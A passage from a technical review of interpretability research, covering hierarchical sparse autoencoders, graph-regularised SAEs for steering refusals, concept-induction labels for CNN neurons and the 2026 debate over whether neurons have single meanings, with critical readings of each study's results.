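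The H-SAE also did better than the standard SAE on two tests of interpretability. On a standard test for absorption, which measures whether a single feature is enough to detect a word's first letter, it had less absorption, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. The other test compared the eight strongest features on the last token of 1,000 English passages and their French, Spanish and German translations. Averaged over the six pairs of languages, the two versions of a passage shared about 4.1 of these features in the H-SAE and 3.4 in the standard SAE. This moderate improvement fits the idea that sub-features can handle details of each language while their parents represent the shared meaning.

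The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. One parent feature fires on text about marriage and has sub-features for divorce and engagement. Other examples are less like a taxonomy. For instance, a parent feature for the Bay Area has a sub-feature for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area rather than a subtype of it.

Muchane and colleagues also trained an H-SAE on Gemma's unembedding vectors, and many of its child features were barely active. For the word "Chicago", a parent feature for cities had a strength of 0.41, but the child selected under it had a strength of at most 0.001 and responded most to words such as "Madrid" and "Barcelona". The H-SAE has to select a child for every active parent, even if none fits. In the same experiments, the features became meaningless without whitening, the rescaling that the theory depends on. For the layer 20 activations, Muchane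 and colleagues only scaled each vector to length 1, so it is unclear whether the theory explains the gains there.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, impose an order on features through the training loss. One version nests dictionaries, so the first 96 features have to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest set is too small to include a feature for every breed, so it should learn "dog" and leave "corgi" to a larger set. It also has to reconstruct activations for corgis without the later corgi feature, which discourages absorption. A second version nests sparsity levels instead. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and eventually from all of them, and the loss gives the most weight to the 64-feature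 reconstruction. Neither version records which features are parents of which, so researchers have to infer this afterwards from which features fire together.

### What a meaningful hierarchy requires

Developers of hierarchical SAEs had each used their own criteria for success. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) sets out a common list of requirements and a score for each.

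| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links in which the child's images are more similar to one another than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the typical images of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
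| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the strengths of the parent and its strongest child, when at least one child fires |

The abstractness score relies on pictures of corgis looking more alike than pictures of dogs in general. To check this, Grandien and colleagues applied the score to ImageNet's human-designed hierarchy. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of the links, so the score detects a real hierarchy.

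The comparison covered six types of SAE: a standard TopK SAE, the two Matryoshka versions, the H-SAE, EWG-SAE and MP-SAE. EWG-SAE puts features into groups and penalises some groups more than others. MP-SAE chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not. All six had about 6,140 features, with 64 active per input. The activations came from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, three models that process images.

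Only the H-SAE has explicit parents and children. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked two features if the parent fired in at least 90% of the cases where the child did, giving more weight to cases where the child fired strongly. They computed the scores on separate images. Because the 90% rule selects for activation implication, a high score on that measure is expected.

They also calculated what random features or links would score. This baseline is 0.5 for abstractness and dominance. For sibling similarity, it is the average similarity between all features of the same SAE, so siblings beat it only if they resemble one another more than arbitrary features do. This is close to a randomised-prior control, since a hierarchy with shuffled children would score about the same.

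### Shallow hierarchies and children without a meaning

The table gives results for CLIP, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features at the third level or deeper | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 13.6% |
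| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 11.5% |

Most of the hierarchies had essentially two levels. The standard TopK SAE did surprisingly well. Its hierarchy covered a third of its features and scored strongly on abstractness and sibling similarity, so some hierarchy emerges without any structural prior. But the TopK SAE's parent features seldom had an active child, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent; EWG-SAE was no better.

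The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries had more consistent activations, but its features were so broad that abstractness was near the random baseline. The version with nested sparsity did best overall and was the only one with a substantial third level. Some of that depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of its features fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. Features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but not much after that.

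In the H-SAE, parents and children fired together consistently, as the gating guarantees, but the abstractness score was close to zero, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. In nearly every link, the child's images were more varied than the parent's. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most activated one of them had no evident theme. Grandien and colleagues attribute this more to the poor quality of the child features than to the hierarchy itself.

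The test may have put the H-SAE at a disadvantage. It had only 361 parents, so that its size matched the other dictionaries, and 32 were active on each input. The average parent therefore fired on 9% of inputs, compared with about 0.2% in an H-SAE with 16,000 parents. Sixteen children may be too few to divide such a broad parent meaningfully.

The equal sizes do make the reconstruction comparison more informative. The H-SAE left slightly more variance unexplained than the TopK SAE on CLIP, and clearly more on DINOv2 (26.5% against 20.3%) and Gemma-4 (21.7% against 19.2%). This suggests that the earlier gain in reconstruction came mostly from the extra features. The H-SAE may still be useful for adding features with little extra compute.

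The original claims were about text, but this test used images. Even for Gemma-4, which is a language model, the SAEs were trained on activations for image patches. The main trends were similar for all three models, so the training method seems to matter more than the choice of vision model. This test leaves open whether the H-SAE's children are more meaningful for text.

The model can still affect which concepts are grouped together. CLIP learned from captioned images, and one parent in its hierarchy covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, apparently because of the word "pool". A hierarchy like WordNet would separate these meanings.

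A hierarchy can also have good activation scores without making semantic sense. MP-SAE produced no hierarchy for CLIP under the 90% rule, but it did produce one when Grandien and colleagues linked features by a different similarity measure. In that hierarchy, the parent activated at least as strongly as the child 94% of the time when both fired, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links.

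A similar gated design has found meaningful children when people supplied the top-level concepts. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used one in image classifiers trained with labels for broad concepts. On artificial pictures of kitchens, it found ingredients such as apples and variants such as red apples, with average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79. Accuracy on the main task was at most one percentage point below that of a model with a shallower hierarchy. However, Hill and colleagues matched each known concept to the best-fitting discovered concept and left out discovered concepts without a match above 0.7, so the scores don't show how many of the other children were meaningless.

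### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent still fires but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains one unit of the dog direction and c units of the corgi direction, so it is (1, c). The SAE's dog feature points along (1, 0), but its corgi feature has picked up some of the dog direction and points along (0.6, 0.8). To reconstruct the activation exactly, the strengths have to be

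corgi = 1.25c and dog = 1 − 0.75c.

The dog feature has a strength of 1 for a dog that is clearly not a corgi (c = 0), but only 0.25 for a clear corgi (c = 1). Someone who checked only whether the feature is on would find nothing wrong, but a user who counted strengths above 0.5 as "dog" would miss the corgi.

A sparsity penalty is lower for this arrangement because the two strengths add up to 1 + 0.5c, whereas separate dog and corgi features would add up to 1 + c. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it reconstructs the activation equally well either way, so its loss doesn't prevent soft absorption.

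In all the SAEs with a hierarchy, parents and children were positively correlated on average, but many parents were negatively correlated with their children. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but not soft absorption. The H-SAE's gate does not reduce soft absorption either, because it controls only whether a child can fire. A strong child does not always indicate a problem. A picture of an egg is clear evidence for "egg" but weaker evidence for "chicken", so Grandien and colleagues expect parents to dominate only on average. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

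### A graph as a penalty

Instead of changing the architecture, researchers can add a penalty that encourages related features to behave alike. Let W be a table of link strengths between features, and let D be a diagonal table with the total link strength of each feature. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W. If Z has a row for each feature and a column for each input, the penalty is

Tr(ZᵀLZ) = Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²,

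where the sum runs over pairs of features and zᵢ is row i of Z, the strengths of feature i on all inputs. Erion and colleagues' penalty for related genes has the same form.

For a graph with three nodes, link "dog" to "corgi" and "dog" to "poodle", each with strength 1. In the order dog, corgi, poodle, the Laplacian has the rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). For a single input, the penalty is

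(dog − corgi)² + (dog − poodle)².

| What fires | Dog | Corgi | Poodle | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and corgi, correct for a corgi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corgi only, as in absorption | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correct pattern and the absorbed one receive the same penalty because the links have no direction. The penalty can encode that dogs and corgis are related, but not that every corgi is a dog. It is lowest when all three features fire equally, which is wrong for any single dog. A Laplacian penalty on feature strengths is therefore a poor way to impose a hierarchy, although it may help keep related features together.

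### A graph from outside the model

Researchers in a training programme proposed using a family tree, a graph known in advance, in a Laplacian penalty after studying artificial vectors for five family relations. Vectors for relations in the same category had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72, compared with 0.18 between categories, and the vectors for "parent" and "sibling" together predicted the one for "uncle" well. This toy experiment measured the structure that the penalty is meant to encourage, but didn't test whether the penalty improves an SAE.

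The group then tried a graph penalty on GPT-2. In *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but connect the activations of different layers. They took the graph from a separate model that measures sentence similarity, so the knowledge came from outside GPT-2, though not from a human ontology.

| Measure | Plain crosscoder | With graph penalty |
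|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (R²) | 0.940 | 0.935 |
| Features that never fired | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| True neighbours among the nearest 64 | 1.29% | 1.34% |
| True neighbours among the nearest 256 | 5.47% | 5.28% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty aligned the features with the sentence graph. But the differences in the last two rows are tiny and go in opposite directions, even though the penalty and the test used the same graph. This may be partly because many features never fired, and two features that are always zero have no difference to penalise.

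A crosscoder with a Gaussian prior that ignored the graph did much worse, with an R² of 0.687. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that adding a Gaussian prior to an SAE worsened its performance without making it more interpretable.

### A graph from the model's own activations

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, got much clearer results with a graph they computed from the model itself. They wanted language models to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The graph's nodes are the 4,096 entries of an activation in Llama-3-8B. Two entries are linked if their values across a set of safety-related prompts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.

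The penalty applies to the SAE's decoder directions instead of its feature strengths. A direction d gives each entry of the activation a weight, and dᵀLd is large when linked entries have very different weights. Yeon and colleagues use a version of L that adjusts for the number of links, so entries with many links do not dominate the penalty. Training also includes a probe that uses the features to predict whether a prompt is harmful.

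After training, they select about 5,200 directions for steering. They score each direction by how smoothly its weights vary over the graph, how well it predicts harm and how much it changes the model's responses. A controller applies the directions only when a request or the text generated so far seems risky. The overall score is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

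On three benchmarks not used for training or tuning, the graph penalty raised this score from 58.8 to 78.9, from 57.3 to 74.1 and from 58.5 to 77.3. The comparison SAE used the same selection procedure and controller. Scores for general knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic were within about one point of that SAE's, so the better refusals did not noticeably reduce performance on these tasks.

Yeon and colleagues also ran a control with a random graph, which few studies of structured priors for SAEs have done. These scores are from the data they used for tuning.

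| Graph | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity above 0.6 | 90.1 |
| Three other measures of similar activity | 82.8–86.7 |
| Random | 60.1 |
| None | 53.6 |

The real graph outperformed the random one by 30 points, so the benefit is not just a general effect of regularisation. The size of the lead is less certain, because Yeon and colleagues chose the threshold and other settings to suit the real graph, and a random graph might do better with settings chosen for it. The comparison is also fair only if both graphs have similar numbers of links.

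The last row is puzzling because the standard SAE, with the same selection procedure and controller, scored 72.5 on the same data in another table. This could be because the graph is used both in the penalty and to select directions. The standard SAE lacks the penalty but can still use the graph for selection, while the version with no graph may have neither. If so, a random graph could lower the score by selecting bad directions, and some of the 30 points would come from selection rather than the penalty. Using the real graph for selection and a random one for the penalty would separate the two effects.

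### Why this graph is not outside knowledge

Yeon and colleagues' graph summarises activations from the same model and prompts that they use to train the SAE. It gives more weight to one kind of pattern in those activations but adds no independent information about what the patterns mean. If the entries for "dog" and "leash" are often active together, the graph links them, whether or not a person would put the two concepts in the same category.

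In the earlier example of a probe with two features, A and B, the features always occur together in the training data, so a graph computed from those data links them. With weights u and v on the two features, the penalty is (u − v)², which is 1 for a probe that uses only A or only B and 0 for the equal mixture. The graph cannot favour A over B, because the two are indistinguishable in the data. A researcher who knows from an earlier experiment that the network uses A can choose between them.

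Yeon and colleagues' method uses some human knowledge. They chose prompts from a range of harm categories, matched them with harmless prompts on sensitive topics, and used the safety labels to train the probe. But the links in the graph come from the model, so the graph's success shows that correlations within an activation are useful for steering, but not that a human ontology would be. Researchers could test an ontology by linking features according to a published classification of harms and comparing the result with the co-activation graph and a scrambled version of the classification.

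## Naming neurons with a class hierarchy from Wikipedia

Yeon and colleagues used their graph while training an SAE. Researchers can also use a hierarchy after training, as a vocabulary for naming a network's existing units. These names cannot affect the network's accuracy, so researchers have to test them directly.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) named hidden neurons in an image classifier using a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They chose the names by concept induction, a form of logical search.

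### From activations to a class name

Concept induction needs positive and negative examples for each neuron. To get them, Dalal and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation on 1,370 photographs. They put photographs that produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest recorded activation in the positive set P, put those that produced 20% or less in the negative set N, and left out the rest.

The search uses lists of objects, not pixels. The photographs came from ADE20K, a data set in which people have marked objects such as doors and windows. Software matched each object's name to the Wikipedia class with the same name, and the hierarchy added the broader classes above it. A program called ECII then looked for a class, or a combination such as "road and car", that applies to every photograph in P and to none in N. If no label does this perfectly, the program returns the best approximations,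 ranked by

coverage = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|,

where Z₁ contains the positive photographs to which the label applies and Z₂ the negative ones to which it does not.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to three of five photographs:

| Photograph | Marked objects | Set | Does "road" apply? | Does "vehicle" apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car, road | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | bus, road | Positive | Yes | Yes |
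| 3 | truck, snow | Positive | No | Yes |
| 4 | road, tree | Negative | Yes | No |
| 5 | bed, lamp | Negative | No | No |

"Road" is correct for photographs 1, 2 and 5, so its coverage is (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6. "Vehicle" is correct for all five, so its coverage is (3 + 2)/5 = 1. The label "vehicle" is available only because the hierarchy lists cars, buses and trucks under it, since nobody marked a "vehicle" in these photographs.

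Coverage is a poor measure when negative photographs greatly outnumber positive ones. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, a label that applies to no photograph has a coverage of 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. This imbalance seems to have inflated the scores in the experiment, where every label had a coverage above 0.96, including some that later failed completely. "Paper towels and jar" scored 0.999, but none of the 87 new images for that label activated the neuron. Dalal and colleagues had intended to reject labels with low coverage but found none. They suggest using the F-measure instead, which would give a label that applies to nothing a score of zero.

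### Testing the names on new images

Dalal and colleagues trained their classifier, a standard vision network called ResNet50V2, to recognise ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. They named the neurons in a layer near the output, since such layers tend to respond to whole objects. Only 50 of the layer's 64 neurons were ever active.

They treated each label as a hypothesis and searched Google Images for it. They used 80% of the images for a first check, which a label passed if at least 80% of its images in that check activated the neuron. For example, 165 of 186 crosswalk images (89%) activated the neuron labeled "crosswalk", compared with 29% of the images for other labels. Twenty of the 50 labels passed.

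For each label, a Mann–Whitney U test ranked the remaining images by how strongly they activated the neuron and checked whether the label's images tended to rank higher than the others. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at p < 0.05. The exception was "building", whose neuron was active for 81% of building images but also for 73% of the others.

The first check was easier to pass than described. Dalal and colleagues state that an image counted only if it reached 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, a threshold of 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. But if 91% of the crosswalk images in the second set had reached that threshold, their average activation would have been at least 8, and the reported average is 4.17. The medians suggest that any activation above zero counted. For each of the 20 neurons, the median activation for other images is zero when fewer than half of them count as activating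 the neuron, and above zero otherwise. A confirmed label therefore seems to mean only that the neuron usually has some activation above zero when the named object is present.

### Comparison with GPT-4 and CLIP

A year later, the group's *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared concept induction with two other sources of names. For the first, they gave the language model GPT-4 the object lists for each neuron's positive photographs and a selection of its negative ones, and asked what the positive photographs had that the negative ones did not. The second, CLIP-Dissect, needs no object lists. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph, then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

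The first two columns of figures in the table are averages calculated from the published results for all active neurons. They show how often a neuron was active for images of its own label and for images of the other labels. The last column counts each label once, even if it passed for several neurons.

| Source of names | Active for own label | Active for other labels | Passed first check | Passed statistical test | Different labels that passed |
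|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 59% | 41% | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 41% | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 36% | 42% | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best, mainly because it produced the largest number of distinct labels. They report 19 for concept induction and 12 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 count leaves out two labels that failed for one neuron but passed for others. One of those failures looks like a misprint, since the reported z-score of −2.4 corresponds to p = 0.016, not 0.164.

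GPT-4's names fit the neurons better than those from concept induction. GPT-4 received the same kind of object lists but no hierarchy, so the comparison provides no evidence that the hierarchy helped. GPT-4 had an advantage because its prompt allowed it to name whole scenes, and the network was trained to recognise scenes. Many of its labels, such as "bathroom" and "kitchen", are the network's output categories. Concept induction gave more specific names, which would be more informative if they were right.

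CLIP-Dissect's result is suspicious and could be due to a mistake in matching labels to neurons. If so, the comparison does not show how good the method is. Its labels fitted slightly worse than labels meant for other neurons, and a neuron it labelled "bedroom" was active for 98% of GPT-4's street scenes but 4% of bedrooms.

Dalal and colleagues also trained a probe on the whole layer for each concept. Linear probes averaged 0.915 accuracy on concept induction's 69 concepts, 0.916 on CLIP-Dissect's 22 and 0.876 on GPT-4's 21. They point out that concept induction's best 22 concepts average 0.960, but picking the best third would raise any method's average. High probe accuracy also isn't evidence that a neuron's name is correct. A probe detected fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy, although only 6% of fire hydrant images activated the neuron named "fire hydrant".

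### Several confirmed names for one neuron

The three methods gave some neurons different names, and more than one name passed both checks. In the table, the first percentage is for images of that label and the second is for images of the method's other labels.

| Neuron | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Night table (90%, 57%) | Bedroom (98%, 63%) | Dresser (95%, 66%) |
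| 18 | Slope (92%, 70%) | Outdoor scenery (92%, 74%) | Dining (93%, 74%) |
| 38 | Letter box and go-cart (28%, 31%) | Living room (95%, 56%) | Bathroom (91%, 33%) |

Every name in the table passed except "letter box and go-cart". The three names for neuron 3 are compatible, since night tables and dressers are usually in bedrooms. But "night table" would also pass if the neuron detected bedrooms, because most comparison images show unrelated things such as roads and skyscrapers. The crosswalk neuron has the same problem. GPT-4 named it "street scene", which fits about as well (92% against 30%), and some of the photographs that activated it most strongly do not seem to contain a crosswalk.

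Closer comparisons would separate these names. Researchers could test neuron 3 on bedrooms without night tables and on night tables in a furniture shop.

Neurons 18 and 38 are harder to explain, because "slope" has little to do with "dining", and living rooms and bathrooms are different kinds of room. Neuron 18 is active for about 70% of all images, so many names could pass. Neuron 38 may respond to something common to many indoor scenes, or to several unrelated things.

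None of these experiments included a scrambled hierarchy as a control. Concept induction's lead of 18 percentage points over the control for names, which used images for other labels, shows that its names carry some information. But most of the names it chose refer to objects like those in the photographs' lists, rather than to broader classes such as "vehicle". Repeating the search with only the object names would show whether the two million classes made any difference.

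### Texture and edges in place of objects

A neuron may also respond to something that no list of objects contains, such as lines or contrast, a possibility the 2023 paper raised. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi replaced the object lists with measurements of the image.

They were studying context bias, in which a classifier relies on the background instead of the plant. An earlier study had trained networks on whole photographs of crops, weeds and flowers, then tested them on 20 × 20 pixel patches from the corners and the centre. Most patches showed little or nothing of the plant, yet accuracy was above chance for six of eight data sets. This was partly because some classes had more images than others, which makes guessing easier.

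The new study used five of these data sets and four kinds of network. Software measured 338 properties of each patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness, and the researchers divided each property's range into intervals. A knowledge graph recorded which interval each patch fell into for each property. The search could then return an expression that is true or false of each patch, such as "edge strength between 0.10 and 0.15".

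The search used 70% of the patches, and the other 30% served as a test. A pairing of a neuron with a family of properties counted as validated if patches that satisfied the expression activated the neuron significantly more than patches that did not (p < 0.05), with at least a medium-sized difference (Cliff's delta ≥ 0.33). Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means that a patch satisfying the expression has the higher activation in about two of every three comparisons with a patch that does not.

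Of 48,013 pairings tested, 13,164 (27%) were validated. If the knowledge graph's measurements had been shuffled among patches, at most about 5% of pairings should have passed. The measurements therefore describe something the neurons respond to.

The share of validated pairings fell with depth in the network:

| Properties | Middle layers | Later middle layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, averaged over data sets and patch positions | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
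| Edges | 64.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gabor filters (stripes at various angles) | 60.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast, direction) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |

A language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which properties to test at which depth. Edges and Gabor filters had the highest rates but were tested only in the middle layers, which exaggerates the overall decline. That choice doesn't fully explain the decline, though, because the rate also fell with depth in three of the four families tested at all three depths (the fourth had low rates throughout). Deep neurons may still respond to meaningful concepts, such as plants or leaves, that these measurements cannot describe. For one family of shape measurements, the search returned only "Thing", the class that contains everything.

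The validation rates did not follow the bias found in the earlier study:

| Data set | Accuracy on patches | Chance | Validated pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50% | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

Dalal and colleagues infer that reliance on background and the interpretability of neurons are separate. But the rates are hard to compare because the data sets differ in size. In Cassava, which has about 21,000 images, 6,046 pairings were significant but only 2,164 of them had a large enough effect. In WeedCrop, which has about 2,800 images, all but one of the 1,642 significant pairings had a large enough effect, so the number of images was probably the limiting factor there. The researchers acknowledge that the results also don't show whether the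 classifiers use these properties, because the study included no interventions.

### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Giving each neuron one name assumes that it has one meaning. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons have several, so the neuron is the wrong unit for human understanding. The best-known example is a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned to SAE features because of such examples.

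In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish this view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix concepts developed by generalisation. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

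Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In these estimates, a neuron's positive and negative activations count as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Mowshowitz warns that this figure is not comparable with the 90%. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate for GPT-2 XL of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

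If Cammarata is right about V shapes, the vocabulary can make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. A search limited to objects would label that neuron "cat", "car" or something broad enough to cover both, while a search that included the angles of contours might find a single expression for it. Cammarata advises describing difficult neurons without using groups of nouns, which is impossible with a hierarchy of objects.

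Other 2026 work supports a return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire.

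In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to a language model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This result doesn't show how many different concepts a neuron adds on different occasions.

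A name based only on a neuron's inputs can miss what the neuron adds to the output. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are otherwise unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John". Concept induction also looks only at what activates a neuron, so it would probably miss the connection too.

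In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. These results support the neurons' interpretations better than plausible names do, because neurons chosen using a wrong interpretation would be unlikely to work.

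Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is not convinced that the overall picture has changed much. According to IBTimes UK's article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. This objection has some merit because a person who looks long enough for a common theme will often find one. A useful control would be to give the same person or program random sets of inputs and count how often it finds one "main job" for a set.

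Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron, Hindustan Times reports. Concept induction is especially prone to incomplete accounts because it uses only the strongest activations as positive examples. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "tornado". If that mode never reached 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, the search would miss it.

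Even a complete account of each neuron might not be enough, because neurons also act in combination. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan if it fires together with a neuron for socks, though neither seems dangerous alone. In 2023, Dalal and colleagues named combinations as the main direction for future work, and noted that their layer of 64 neurons has about 2⁶⁴ combinations, far too many to test one by one.
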